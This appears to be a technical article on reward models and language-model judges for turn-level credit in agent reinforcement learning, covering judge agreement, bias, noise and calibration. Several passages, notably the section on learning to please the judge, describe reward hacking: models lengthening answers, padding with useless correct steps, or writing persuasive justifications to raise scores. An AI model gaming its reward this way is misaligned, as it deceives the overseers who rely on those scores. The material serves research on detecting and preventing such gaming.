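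Such disagreements may be fairly common. The two judges' scores for the final state differed on average by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.2 points on the original scale. If every disagreement was by a single point, the judges gave different scores to about one dialogue in five.

How lenient a judge is can also depend on what it is scoring. In Hy-MultiTurn, Qwen 3.6 was 3 to 4 percentage points more lenient than the other judges, but the judges' scores for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, differed by as much as 8.7 points. If a turn judge were lenient only towards searches, subtracting the same mean from every turn's score would still leave searches with an advantage.

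### How far the dementia-care result reaches

Song and colleagues argue that another training judge would have produced the same ranking, so their agent probably didn't exploit Qwen's preferences. The rho of 0.91 only partly supports this, because it was calculated on dialogues pooled from 200 scenarios, while training compares ten attempts at one scenario. In Landesberg's study, such pooling made GPT-5 look considerably better at comparing replies to the same prompt than it was.

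The 2,000 dialogues also came from the finished agent, which had already been trained to score well with Qwen. If it had picked up a habit that Qwen overrates and used it in every dialogue, all of Qwen's scores would rise but the rank correlation would not change. The absolute difference is a better check, and it was 0.05 for the total score, so Qwen can't have rated the agent more than about 0.05 higher than DeepSeek did on average. This is reassuring, provided that DeepSeek doesn't overrate the same habit.

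Neither figure shows how the judges would have ranked the agent's early attempts, which contained different mistakes and shaped what it learned. A more direct test would be to score saved dialogues from several stages of training and compare the judges' rankings within each scenario.

The study also has no agreement figures for judges' turn scores, because no judge scored the turns. T²-GRPO takes its turn rewards from labels that the patient simulator produces, such as crying or pushing the caregiver away. Fixed rules convert these labels into levels of distress and resistance from 0 to 3, and a turn earns a reward if it lowers them. On 300 patient turns, the levels matched the majority rating of three experts 78.6% of the time for distress and 81.2% for resistance, with weighted kappas of 0.71 and 0.74.

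Each reward depends on the level before the caregiver's turn and the level after it. If errors are independent, both distress levels are correct for about 62% of turns (0.786²), and both resistance levels for about 66%. Equal errors in the two levels would cancel, so the share of correct rewards may be somewhat higher. Turn rewards computed without a language-model judge therefore still contain errors.

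### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two judges label turns good or bad, each is right on 60% of them, and they agree on 85%. With only two labels, exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree, which is on 15% of turns. Because both are equally accurate, each is right alone on 7.5% of turns, so both are right on 52.5%.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 52.5% | 7.5% | 60% |
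| A wrong | 7.5% | 32.5% | 40% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The two judges are both wrong on 32.5% of turns. If a trainer kept only the turns on which they agree, 38% of the labels would still be wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 52% of turns, so most of the reliability suggested by their agreement comes from shared mistakes.

For two labels, the general formula is

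both wrong = (1 + agreement − accuracy of A − accuracy of B) / 2

The judges' agreement rate therefore limits how accurate they can be, but it doesn't guarantee any accuracy. In Proactivity-Gym, the judges agreed on 73.3% of the decisions about the urgent task. One of them must be wrong on each of the other 26.7%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 86.7% and could be far lower.

The two judges that flagged safety violations in Song's study may have agreed on a doubtful standard. They disagreed on 47 of 2,000 dialogues, with a kappa of 0.87, which implies that each flagged about 10%. But when Claude Opus 4.7 evaluated the same trained agent in the main test, it found violations in only 2.1% of dialogues. This is not a direct comparison, because the samples differed and the instructions may have too. If the gap is real, both judges were several times stricter than Claude Opus 4.7, and their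 agreement can't show which standard is correct.

Judges may also share a mistaken idea of what to measure. In Proactivity-Gym, the two judges' trust scores correlated at 0.89 with each other, and their average correlated at 0.70 with the agent's capability. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for understandability, although it acted with the degree of independence the user wanted in only 52.4% of tasks. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's wishes overstepped them. People and judges saw different material, but the contrast suggests that both judges gave too little weight to overstepping.

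Shared training data is one likely cause of shared errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some also train on other models' outputs. They may therefore reward the same signs of careful work, such as a confident summary or an additional check. A shared prompt can also cause shared errors. If the log omits a tool's error message, every judge that reads it may approve the failed call. Fan, Chen and colleagues closely examined two judges on AgentProcessBench, and both approved too many steps, so replacing one with the other would not remove that bias.

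Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. On a yes/no question, three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 80% if they all make the same errors. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang et al., 2026) used a vote to label which tools depend on the results of others, then rewarded its agent for plans that matched the labels. Kimi K2.6, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro voted, and GPT-5.1 broke ties.

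Zhong's team compared the average scores of a three-judge panel with human scores. For role-play, 63% of the panel's averages fell in the band closest to the human scores, compared with 58% of the scores from DeepSeek-R1 alone. For explanations of the murder, the figures were 48% and 46%. These small gains are consistent with the judges making the same errors, but DeepSeek-R1 may also have been a good judge on its own.

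### Judges from the agent's own family

A judge may prefer text from its own model family, perhaps because the style is familiar. Harfi and colleagues found signs of this in judgments of replies sent after the user had said the task was finished. GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 percentage points when GPT-5.4 judged, but by 8.2 points when Claude Opus 4.7 judged and 5.0 when Kimi K2.6 judged.

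Self-preference is a plausible explanation, but a judge that uses the top and bottom labels more often would also widen the gaps between models. The 50 dialogues contain only about 48 of these replies per model, so the leads are imprecise. Changing the judge doesn't remove all of GPT-5.4's influence, because all three judges applied criteria GPT-5.4 had written.

Ye's team looked for the same effect after adjusting for each judge's leniency and each model's ability. Judges gave models from their own family only 0.4 percentage points more, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Checklists with fixed answers may leave judges less discretion than ProactBench's criteria do, but the two studies also used different models, which could explain the different results.

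Researchers often train an agent with a judge from the same model family. Song's team trained a Qwen3.5-9B agent with a Qwen3.5 judge, and Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B agent with Qwen3-235B as the judge. If the judge prefers the attempts that sound most like its own writing, training would strengthen that style, whether or not those attempts were better. A fixed bonus for Qwen's style, the same for every attempt in a group, would do no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes it.

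Leaderboard studies compare different models, so they don't measure whether a judge from an agent's own model family ranks that agent's attempts differently from an outside judge. A more relevant test would have both judges rank many attempts by the same agent. If the tasks had verifiable results, the test would also show which ranking was more accurate.

In ParaAgent, the judge also affects the reward for good planning, because ParaAgent multiplies that reward by the answer's score, limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the judge wrongly gives a correct answer 0, the agent also loses its reward for the planning that led to it. The same plan could therefore receive different credit under a different judge, even though fixed rules check the plan itself.

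### How much does one judge disagree with itself?

Before attributing disagreement to the choice of model, a team needs to know how often the same judge's scores change between runs. To measure this baseline, the team can have the same model score the same saved turns again with the same prompt. Even with random sampling turned off, small differences in computation can change a score.

Suppose judge A changes 8% of its yes/no labels on a second run, judge B is equally variable, and A and B disagree on 12% of turns. If random variation affects all turns equally and the judges had the same underlying opinions, they would disagree on about 8% anyway. If their underlying opinions differ on a share d of the turns, then

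0.12 = 0.08 × (1 − d) + 0.92 × d, so d ≈ 5%

Without the repeat run, the team would blame the change of model for more than twice as much disagreement as it caused.

Random variation also lowers the correlation between judges. If two runs of A correlate at 0.90, and so do two runs of B, the expected correlation between A and B is at most √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.90. A measured correlation of 0.81 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90 between the judges' average scores over many runs. This correction depends on accurate estimates of repeatability, and it should use turns from the same trajectories, because pooling easy and hard tasks inflates repeat correlations too.

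Comparing judges requires having them score the same saved runs, so that only the judging changes. Ye and colleagues ran every model three times, and Proactivity-Gym repeated each combination of scenario and user three times. These repeats show how much the agents' behaviour varies, but each one gives the judges new text to score.

Averaging several runs would hardly change the scores of a judge that repeats its mistakes, as Qwen 3 8B did in the study by Norman and colleagues. For a less consistent judge, averaging reduces random error but not the error caused by its stable preferences.

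Small changes to the prompt are a useful second baseline, because two teams using the same judge will rarely write the same prompt. JEV's scores changed considerably when Liu, Zhu and colleagues reworded their prompt, so comparing two judges with different prompts can't show whether the judge or the prompt caused the difference in scores.

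## What happens to an agent trained on inaccurate turn scores?

Random errors in turn scores mostly slow training, because they tend to cancel out over many attempts. Systematic errors teach the agent the wrong behaviour, and more training reinforces it. Scores can also carry too little information to matter. On WebShop, one prompted judge raised an agent's success rate by only 1.5 points over plain GRPO, less than the variation between runs.

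Suppose one turn, the culprit, caused a ten-turn attempt to fail. The judge names one turn as the culprit and is right half the time. The trainer gives the named turn a penalty of 1. The table shows the average penalty for each turn when the culprit is not the last turn.

| | Culprit | Last turn | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, penalty split evenly | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Judge's errors spread evenly | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
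| Judge's errors always on the last turn | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A judge that blames the wrong turn half the time still targets the penalty far better than dividing it equally among all turns, provided its errors are spread evenly. Over 20 failed runs, it blames the turn with the mistake about ten times and any given correct turn about once. But if the errors always fall on the last turn, training discourages that turn as strongly as the real mistake. The last turn is usually the answer, so the agent would learn to avoid answering.

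A judge with an average accuracy of 50% can also miss some kinds of culprit almost every time. On TraceElephant, judges found only 8% of the labelled steps in the first third of Magentic-One's logs. At that rate, an early culprit in a ten-turn attempt would get an average penalty of 0.08, less than it would get with no judge.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge labels each turn good (1) or bad (0) and gets a share e of the labels wrong at random. Good turns then score 1 − e on average and bad turns score e, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. With 20% errors the gap is 0.6, and with 40% it is 0.2. The gap still points the right way, but the trainer needs more turns to detect it. The number needed is proportional to

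e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)²

Going from 20% to 40% errors therefore requires about 13 times as many turns for the same confidence.

Fan and colleagues divide the scores by their standard deviation, which can hide this weakness because scores that are pure noise end up with the same spread as perfect ones. When the scores have a weight of 1, pure noise doubles the variance of a turn's advantage, so the trainer needs about twice as many attempts to get an equally precise update.

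Errors count as random only if nothing the agent controls predicts them. Suppose a judge approves 85% of useful searches and 95% of repeated searches, because a repetition looks like careful checking. At first, only 5% of the agent's searches are repetitions. The judge is then right about 81% of searches, but its scores favour repetition. The outcome reward does little to correct this, since a repeated search rarely makes a right answer wrong. If training raises the share of repetitions to half, the figures change as follows:

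| | At the start | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches | 5% | 50% |
| Searches the judge approves | 85.5% | 90% |
| Judge's accuracy | 81% | 45% |

The judge has not changed and its average score has risen, so a chart of that score would look like progress. But the judge's accuracy measured at the start of training is weak evidence of its accuracy on the trained agent.

### Turn rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

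A trainer can add turn rewards in a way that doesn't change which policy is best, even if the judge is wrong. In *potential-based shaping*, the judge rates states instead of turns. The rating Φ(s), called the potential, measures how promising state s is, for example as an estimated chance of success. Each turn earns the change in potential:

F(t) = Φ(state after turn t) − Φ(state before turn t)

The end of every attempt has a potential of 0. When we add up F over an attempt, the ratings in between cancel and leave −Φ(start). All attempts at a task start from the same state, so they all receive the same total, whatever the agent does. (If the trainer discounts later rewards, it must multiply the first term by the discount factor.)

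Ordinary progress scores lack this protection. If an agent in ALFWorld gets 0.3 each time it puts a mug in a cabinet, it can raise its total by taking the mug out and putting it back. With potentials, taking the mug out subtracts exactly the amount that putting it in added.

The guarantee holds only if the trainer credits each turn with its own change in potential and all later changes. The table applies this rule to the failed search for the opera house architect, using invented estimates and an outcome reward of 0.

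| Turn | Estimated chance of success, before → after | Turn's own change | Outcome plus this and all later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the architect | 0.50 → 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| 2. Open the page on Hall | 0.55 → 0.20 | −0.35 | −0.55 |
| 3. Look up Hall's birth | 0.20 → 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| 4. Repeat the lookup | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 5. Answer "1931" | 0.15 → 0 (end) | −0.15 | −0.15 |

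Suppose the judge wrongly rates the state after the click on Hall at 0.70. The click's own change becomes +0.15, so a trainer that used only this column would encourage the click. In the last column, the click still gets −0.55, because turn 3's change drops by the same 0.50 that the click gained.

Each value in the last column is the outcome minus the judge's estimate before the turn. An error in that estimate shifts the value of every action from that state equally, so it can add noise but can't make one action look better than another. But a single attempt no longer shows which turn caused the failure. The sensible opening search gets −0.50 here, and only its results in other attempts show that it was sound.

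This guarantee doesn't cover the additive scheme used by Fan's and Liu's teams, because that scheme gives each turn only its own score. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the judge is given the whole trajectory, because the judge might then rate the same starting state differently in successful and failed attempts.

### Scores that are the same for everyone

In GRPO with a single advantage per attempt, potential-based shaping has no effect at all, because it adds the same amount to every attempt in the group. A judge that gives every attempt the same score is equally irrelevant. *Correct Is Not Enough* includes the short proof. Let each reward be r(i) = s(i) + c, where c is the same for the whole group. Then

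r(i) − mean(r) = s(i) + c − (mean(s) + c) = s(i) − mean(s)

Adding c doesn't change the standard deviation either, so every advantage stays the same. Constant turn scores that the trainer centres also leave the advantages unchanged.

Constant scores affect training if the trainer adds them up over an attempt without correcting for length. At 0.9 per turn, a five-turn attempt earns 4.5 and a ten-turn attempt earns 9, so the agent is rewarded for taking more turns.

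The same paper shows what happens in practice when a judge's scores are nearly constant. It trains one model, the planner, to write out the reasoning for a problem. A second, frozen model, the executor, turns that reasoning into code. Half of the planner's reward comes from whether the code passes its tests. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning multiplied by the reasoning's *uplift*, the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it.

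When Qwen2.5-7B scored quality using a written rubric, it gave 573 of 600 samples the top score. The paper compares this scorer with one trained on both sound and deliberately flawed reasoning. All figures are for a Qwen2.5-7B planner.

| Reward for the planner | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Tests only | 52.3% |
| Tests, plus prompted judge × uplift | 51.5% |
| Tests, plus trained scorer × uplift | 54.9% |
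| Tests, plus trained scorer alone | 51.5% |

The quality score is almost always 1, so the second half of the reward is just the uplift, which on average ranks the attempts at a problem exactly as the tests do. It is therefore unsurprising that the judge added nothing. The 0.7-point loss is about nine of 1,228 problems and may be noise. Using five executor runs instead of three should measure uplift more precisely, but it lowered the result from 54.9% to 53.2%, a bigger change than the one attributed to the judge.

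The last row suggests that high accuracy on labelled data does not guarantee a useful training reward. The trained scorer ranked sound reasoning above a flawed version in 99% of pairs on mathematics problems held out from its training. But the same kind of scorer did no better than the saturated judge when its score was added directly to the reward for coding. Coherent reasoning can score highly and still contribute little because it omits the one detail the executor needs.

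Multiplying by uplift limits the damage a wrong quality score can do. If m is the quality score, from 0 to 1, and u is the uplift, the part of the expected reward that depends on the reasoning is

0.5 × (1 + m) × u

The score can at most double the measured effect. It can change the order of two helpful pieces of reasoning, but it can't rank a harmful one above a helpful one. However, the trainer still has to measure uplift by running the executor repeatedly, and judges are meant to make those runs unnecessary.

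### Turn rewards for agents

Checks on what the environment returned can replace a judge if the task is simple enough. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that can search Wikipedia once and then has to answer. The first turn gets a reward of 0.2 if the search runs correctly and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The final message gets up to 1.5 for the right answer, plus small amounts for correct formatting.

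When each of these rewards went to the turn that earned it, the agent always ran its search correctly and gave an exactly matching answer 50% of the time. Baselines that spread one advantage over the whole trajectory failed to use the search tool and matched the answer 20–30% of the time. The gain is large, but the task had only two turns and a simple test of whether the first one worked.

Even verifiable rewards can be inaccurate for a turn. In the opera house task, a page about an unrelated subject would earn the 0.5 if it contained "1918". The rewards also change which policy is best, because an agent that already knows the answer loses up to 0.7 by skipping the search. Such an agent would learn to search anyway, which may be what the developers want, but it would not learn this from a reward for the outcome alone.

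Li, Rodriguez and Leventis compared a judge with other sources of turn credit in a Stanford course project, *Hybrid Advantage Shaping with Goal-Aware Attention for Per-Turn Credit Assignment*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave each turn a blend of two advantages:

A(i,t) = α · A(i) + (1 − α) · A_turn(i,t)

Setting α = 1 gives plain GRPO. The experiments used α = 0.5 and changed only the source of the turn credit. One version used stored labels from a language-model judge, and another used progress signals from the environment. A third used TurnRD, a small network trained on the agent's own past attempts. It learns to predict the final reward and divide it among the turns. The table gives the success rates on WebShop over three runs.

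| Training | Success rate | Gain over plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of correct solutions only | 40.0% | |
| Plain GRPO | 80.5% ± 2.0 | |
| With judge's labels | 82.0% ± 4.0 | 1.5 points |
| With progress signals | 86.0% ± 2.0 | 5.5 points |
| With TurnRD | 91.3% ± 3.0 | 10.8 points |

The judge's gain of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 2.6, so we can't tell from these results whether its labels helped, did nothing or did slight harm. TurnRD's 9.3-point lead over the judge is more convincing because it is about three standard errors.

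The comparison still has weaknesses. Li and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same kind of held-out test that produced the reported score. A test of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 4 points at this level. Picking the best of several checkpoints therefore inflates the results, probably more for methods whose results fluctuate more. TurnRD's training could also use the environment's progress signals, so some of its advantage may come from information the judge lacked.

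The students attribute TurnRD's lead to its training on the agent's own attempts, which lets it adapt as the agent changes. This is plausible because a turn's credit depends on what the current agent would do next, and fixed labels don't change with the agent. But TurnRD is also inaccurate at first. In a pilot on ALFWorld, the success rate was 62% with the even blend, 56% when the turn credit had a weight of 0.75, and 46% with plain GRPO.

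TurnRD also shifts its credits so that they add up to the attempt's outcome reward. A trainer could do the same with a judge's scores. In the failed opera house search, the judge's scores of 0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 1.6. Subtracting 0.32 from each gives +0.48, −0.22, +0.08, −0.22 and −0.12, which add up to the outcome of 0. The judge's scores then affect how credit is divided between turns but can't raise an attempt's total. A padded turn that scores above the attempt's average would still gain credit, and the other turns would lose the same amount.

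The WebShop result doesn't contradict the gains that Fan's and Liu's teams reported with JEV, because the judges, questions and ways of adding the scores all differed.

### Penalising wrong steps in mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of step scores than web tasks, because a calculation is usually right or wrong on its own. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, had an off-the-shelf language model read each solution and list its wrong steps in one pass. Every token then receives

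reward = 2 × (answer correct) − 1 × (token in a wrong step)

A sound step in a correct solution gets 2 and a wrong step gets 1. If an incorrect answer counts as 0, sound steps in a failed solution get 0 and wrong ones get −1. The outcome has twice the weight of the critique, so a wrong step in a correct solution ranks above a sound step in a failed one. This weighting prevents a mistaken critique from reversing the preference for correct answers, but it also prevents an accurate critique from rewarding good work in a failed attempt, which is one of the main reasons for scoring turns.

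To reduce random errors, Xie and colleagues request several critiques and combine them. A majority vote penalises steps that at least half of the critiques flag, and an intersection vote penalises only steps that all of them flag. Suppose each of three independent critiques catches 70% of wrong steps and falsely flags 10% of sound ones:

| Rule | Wrong steps penalised | Sound steps penalised |
|---|---|---|
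| One critique | 70% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 2.8% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

In practice the critiques come from the same model and prompt, so they will share some errors, which no vote can remove.

Xie and colleagues report that CAPO beat supervised training and other reinforcement-learning methods on four mathematics benchmarks and three others when training Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They also found that step penalties are harder to learn from early in training, when correct steps often don't lead to a correct answer. The penalties become more useful later, when many solutions reach the right answer and differ mainly in their steps.

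### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on models that write a single answer to a medical or scientific question. The judge scores the whole answer, so these experiments don't test credit for individual turns, but they show how a judge's errors affect GRPO.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small Qwen models on rewards based on a list of criteria for each question. They varied how the judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, assessed each criterion. They measured the judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models on four test sets.

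| Change to the judging | Judge's accuracy | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true/false, GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | Higher in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true/false, Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | Higher in 3 of 8 comparisons |
| Verdict first, then explanation | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 settings | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 |
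| All criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Higher in 6 of 16 comparisons |

Accuracy and training value moved in opposite directions in the first two rows. One likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group, and ratings reduced ties between responses in all eight settings. If seven of eight responses meet a criterion, a judge that answers "true" for all eight is right 87.5% of the time but gives GRPO no differences to learn from. A judge that rates them in roughly the right order, but puts two on the wrong side of the pass mark, is right only 75% of the time but still gives GRPO useful differences.

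The advantage was small, though. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings raised the trained models' scores by an average of 0.011 on a 0-to-1 scale, and several of the differences were within the variation between runs. The gold labels also come from language models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with stronger models. For ratings, the measured accuracy depends on how the researchers convert them to true or false.

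In the last two rows, higher accuracy went with higher training value, so accuracy still matters. But a test that only counts correct verdicts may not show whether the scores distinguish between attempts.

The last row is also relevant to turn scores, because Fan and colleagues asked JEV about many steps in one request. When Qwen2.5-3B assessed all criteria together, it approved more of them at every position in the list, with the largest increases near the beginning and in the middle. A turn judge with the same bias would favour earlier turns regardless of what the agent did. GPT-OSS-20B showed much less of this bias, and JEV, a different kind of model, may not have it.

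### Changing and combining the judges

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) kept the criteria fixed and changed only the judge. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions and tested it on the English part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. Because GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the main grader, the team had GLM-5.3-Flash regrade most of the models' answers.

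| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.335 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |

Training with every judge improved the model, but among the five judges in the main comparison, the best produced about twice the gain of the worst (0.082 versus 0.039). A judge's price did not reliably predict the gain. GPT-4o cost about $18 per training run and GPT-4o-mini about $1, yet the model trained with GPT-4o was slightly worse by either grader's scores.

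Part of the spread between judges may be due to chance. In a related test on 1,000 of the prompts, the team excluded responses on which two judges strongly disagreed. Excluding 2% of responses lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while excluding 5% raised it to 0.330. The filter alone is unlikely to explain these changes, so scores probably vary by several hundredths between training runs, roughly as much as they vary between judges.

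On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the choice of judge mattered less. Averaged over ten orders of the answer options, the models trained with single judges scored between 36.1% and 38.4%, and the untrained model scored 37.0%.

A model trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.307 on HealthBench, higher than one trained on Gemini's ratings alone (0.296) but lower than one trained on DeepSeek's (0.338). The team's own method, RaRE, uses a modified version of this average.

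First, it gives more weight to a judge whose rating has lower variance. The judge's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 yield an average rating and a variance, and the judge's weight is 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge gives exactly 4, and another averages 3 with a variance of 1. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 ≈ 3.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

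Second, RaRE ignores a response if the judges' ratings differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points on the five-point scale for the medical questions). It replaces that response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses in the group, which makes its advantage zero.

| Judges and method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini + DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini + DeepSeek, average, disagreements ignored | 0.347 |
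| DeepSeek + GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek + GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements ignored (RaRE) | 0.364 |

RaRE also scored highest, at 0.355, when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the answers. Weighting by confidence did not help on its own, probably because a judge can be confident and wrong. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped filter out disagreements, the score rose from 0.339 to 0.342, so filtering isn't enough by itself either.

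In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the responses that the filter removed because the judges disagreed. In one case, the criteria required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

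Filtering kept the model from earning a high reward for this answer, but it also removed the penalty that DeepSeek's rating would have produced. The equivalent for turn scores would be to set a disputed turn's score to zero after centring, so that only the outcome determines the turn's advantage.

### Learning to please the judge

A model exploits its judge when it learns to raise the judge's scores without doing the task better. The second column of HealthBench grades shows signs of this. When GLM-5.3-Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the scores of the models trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o as judges fell by 0.031 and 0.051, while the score of the model trained with DeepSeek fell by only 0.007. The first two models had probably learned something that OpenAI's judges score higher than GLM does. The models trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek tied under the first grader, but the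 DeepSeek-trained model scored 0.024 higher under GLM.

Responses also became much longer. Liu, Harrington and colleagues measured this on the 1,000-prompt subset, where they cut off answers at about 1,024 tokens.

| Training judge | Average length in characters | Responses of at least 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16% |
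| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% |

The length penalty cut responses by more than half and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314, which means much of the extra text was unnecessary. Some of that improvement may come from this evaluation's limit on response length, which cuts off the end of long answers. The limit certainly hurt the model trained with gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.322 on the full test with a much higher limit but only 0.208 here, below the untrained model.

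An agent's output can grow longer even when it isn't exploiting a judge. In the planner experiment, training on test results without a judge lengthened the reasoning from 128 to 166 tokens, while the reward with the trained scorer and uplift kept it at 136. Xie and colleagues also saw solutions grow longer as accuracy improved, and interpreted this as useful exploration.

When they made the penalty for wrong steps too large, however, solutions grew longer, the reward per token rose and fewer final answers were correct. The model had learned to write long sequences of simple steps that were correct but didn't help to solve the problem. Giving more weight to the outcome fixed this. A more accurate critic would not have, because the steps really were correct.

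Zeng and colleagues describe a similar finding from PURE, a method for training reasoning models. When a trainer adds up the scores of all steps, a model can focus on producing high-scoring steps and become wordy instead of solving the problem. PURE instead bases credit on the lowest-scoring step, so extra easy steps can't make up for a bad one. However, if the judge wrongly gives a single good step a low score, that can affect the credit for the whole solution.

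An agent trained with a turn-level judge has also behaved this way. Fan and colleagues' WebShop agent learned to browse more and buy less because JEV scored purchases low, even though the individual scores were reasonable.

An agent could also learn to raise its turn scores by writing a convincing reason for each action, without choosing better actions. A judge that reads the whole log sees the agent's own account of its work, and judges relied heavily on that account in Xu and Gao's tests. The checks in Zeng's study largely prevent this because they look for the answer in the text that the search engine returned, so the agent can't earn the reward by describing its search as successful.

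## How much weight should a training team give the scores?

A team should give turn scores only as much weight as its own tests support, and it can start with the tests that need the least compute. Scoring saved trajectories several times shows whether the scores are repeatable. Rerunning the agent from a sample of turns shows whether higher scores correspond to better results. Training on shuffled scores shows whether it matters which turn gets which score. If a judge clearly fails an early test, the team can skip the later ones.

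### Score the same turns three times

The team starts with saved trajectories from its own agent, for example four attempts at each of 50 tasks, with successes, failures and a wide range of lengths. Judge A scores every turn twice. Judge B, a model from another family, scores every turn once, with the same prompt and the same version of the log. The team then computes kappa and the rank correlation within trajectories, separately for short and long ones. These figures are invented:

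| Length | Kappa, A with B | Correlation, A with itself | Correlation, A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 turns | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 11–30 turns | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| More than 30 turns | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Judge A's scores are consistent across repeated runs at every trajectory length, so random variation explains little of the gap between the judges. The judges rank the turns very differently on the longest trajectories, and an agent would probably learn different habits from each. The team could use the scores only on shorter trajectories, or test the long ones separately in the next step. If the agreement between A's runs had been only 0.3, the team would first need to average several of them.

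High agreement between judges would not show that their scores are right, because two judges can share the same mistakes. A team can quickly catch gross mistakes by having the judge score steps whose quality is known in advance. Fan and colleagues tested their ALFWorld question on 240 trajectories that mixed expert and random actions. JEV's scores averaged 0.92 for picking up an object the task named and 0.07 for picking up any other. For WebShop, they compared four wordings on scripted episodes and chose one that separated right from wrong steps of the same kind better than their first attempt. Real mistakes are usually harder to spot than random actions, so a judge can pass this test and still fail on the agent's own attempts.

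Before the first update, the team should also average the scores for each kind of action and check that actions that complete a task don't score below average. Purchases did on WebShop, where the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations of a pilot run.

### Calibrate the scores with reruns

Next, the team draws about 200 turns at random from the current agent's attempts. For each one, it restores the state before the turn and runs the agent to the end twice, once after the recorded turn and once after a new turn that the agent chooses in the same state. The difference between the two outcomes, D, is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the turn's credit. The team then fits a line:

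D = a + b · s

Here s is the judge's score, and the slope b is how much a turn's credit rises, on average, when its score rises by 1.

Both runs must be new. A judge that saw the original attempt succeed may have scored all its turns generously, so reusing that outcome could make the slope positive even if the attempt succeeded by luck.

In this invented example, the judge gives half of the turns a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.7:

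| Judge's score | Turns | Only the recorded turn leads to success | Only the new turn leads to success | Same outcome | Average D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 | −0.10 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 28 | 23 | 49 | +0.05 |

The slope is (0.05 + 0.10) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.30, so turns that score 0.5 higher have 15 percentage points more credit on average. The average D over all 200 turns is −0.025. It should be close to zero because the same agent chose both turns in each pair. An average far from zero would suggest that the reruns don't restore the state properly or that the recorded turns came from an older version of the agent.

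Each D can only be −1, 0 or 1, while a turn's credit may be a few hundredths, so most of D is luck. To see why this doesn't bias the slope, write D = Δ + e, where Δ is the true credit and e is the luck in the two new runs. The slope is then

b = cov(s, Δ) / var(s) + cov(s, e) / var(s)

The first term is the relationship the team wants to measure. The judge's score can't depend on luck in runs that it never saw, so the second term averages zero. In any one sample it may push the slope up or down, which widens the interval. The standard error is roughly

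SD of D / (SD of s × √n) = 0.71 / (0.25 × √200) ≈ 0.20

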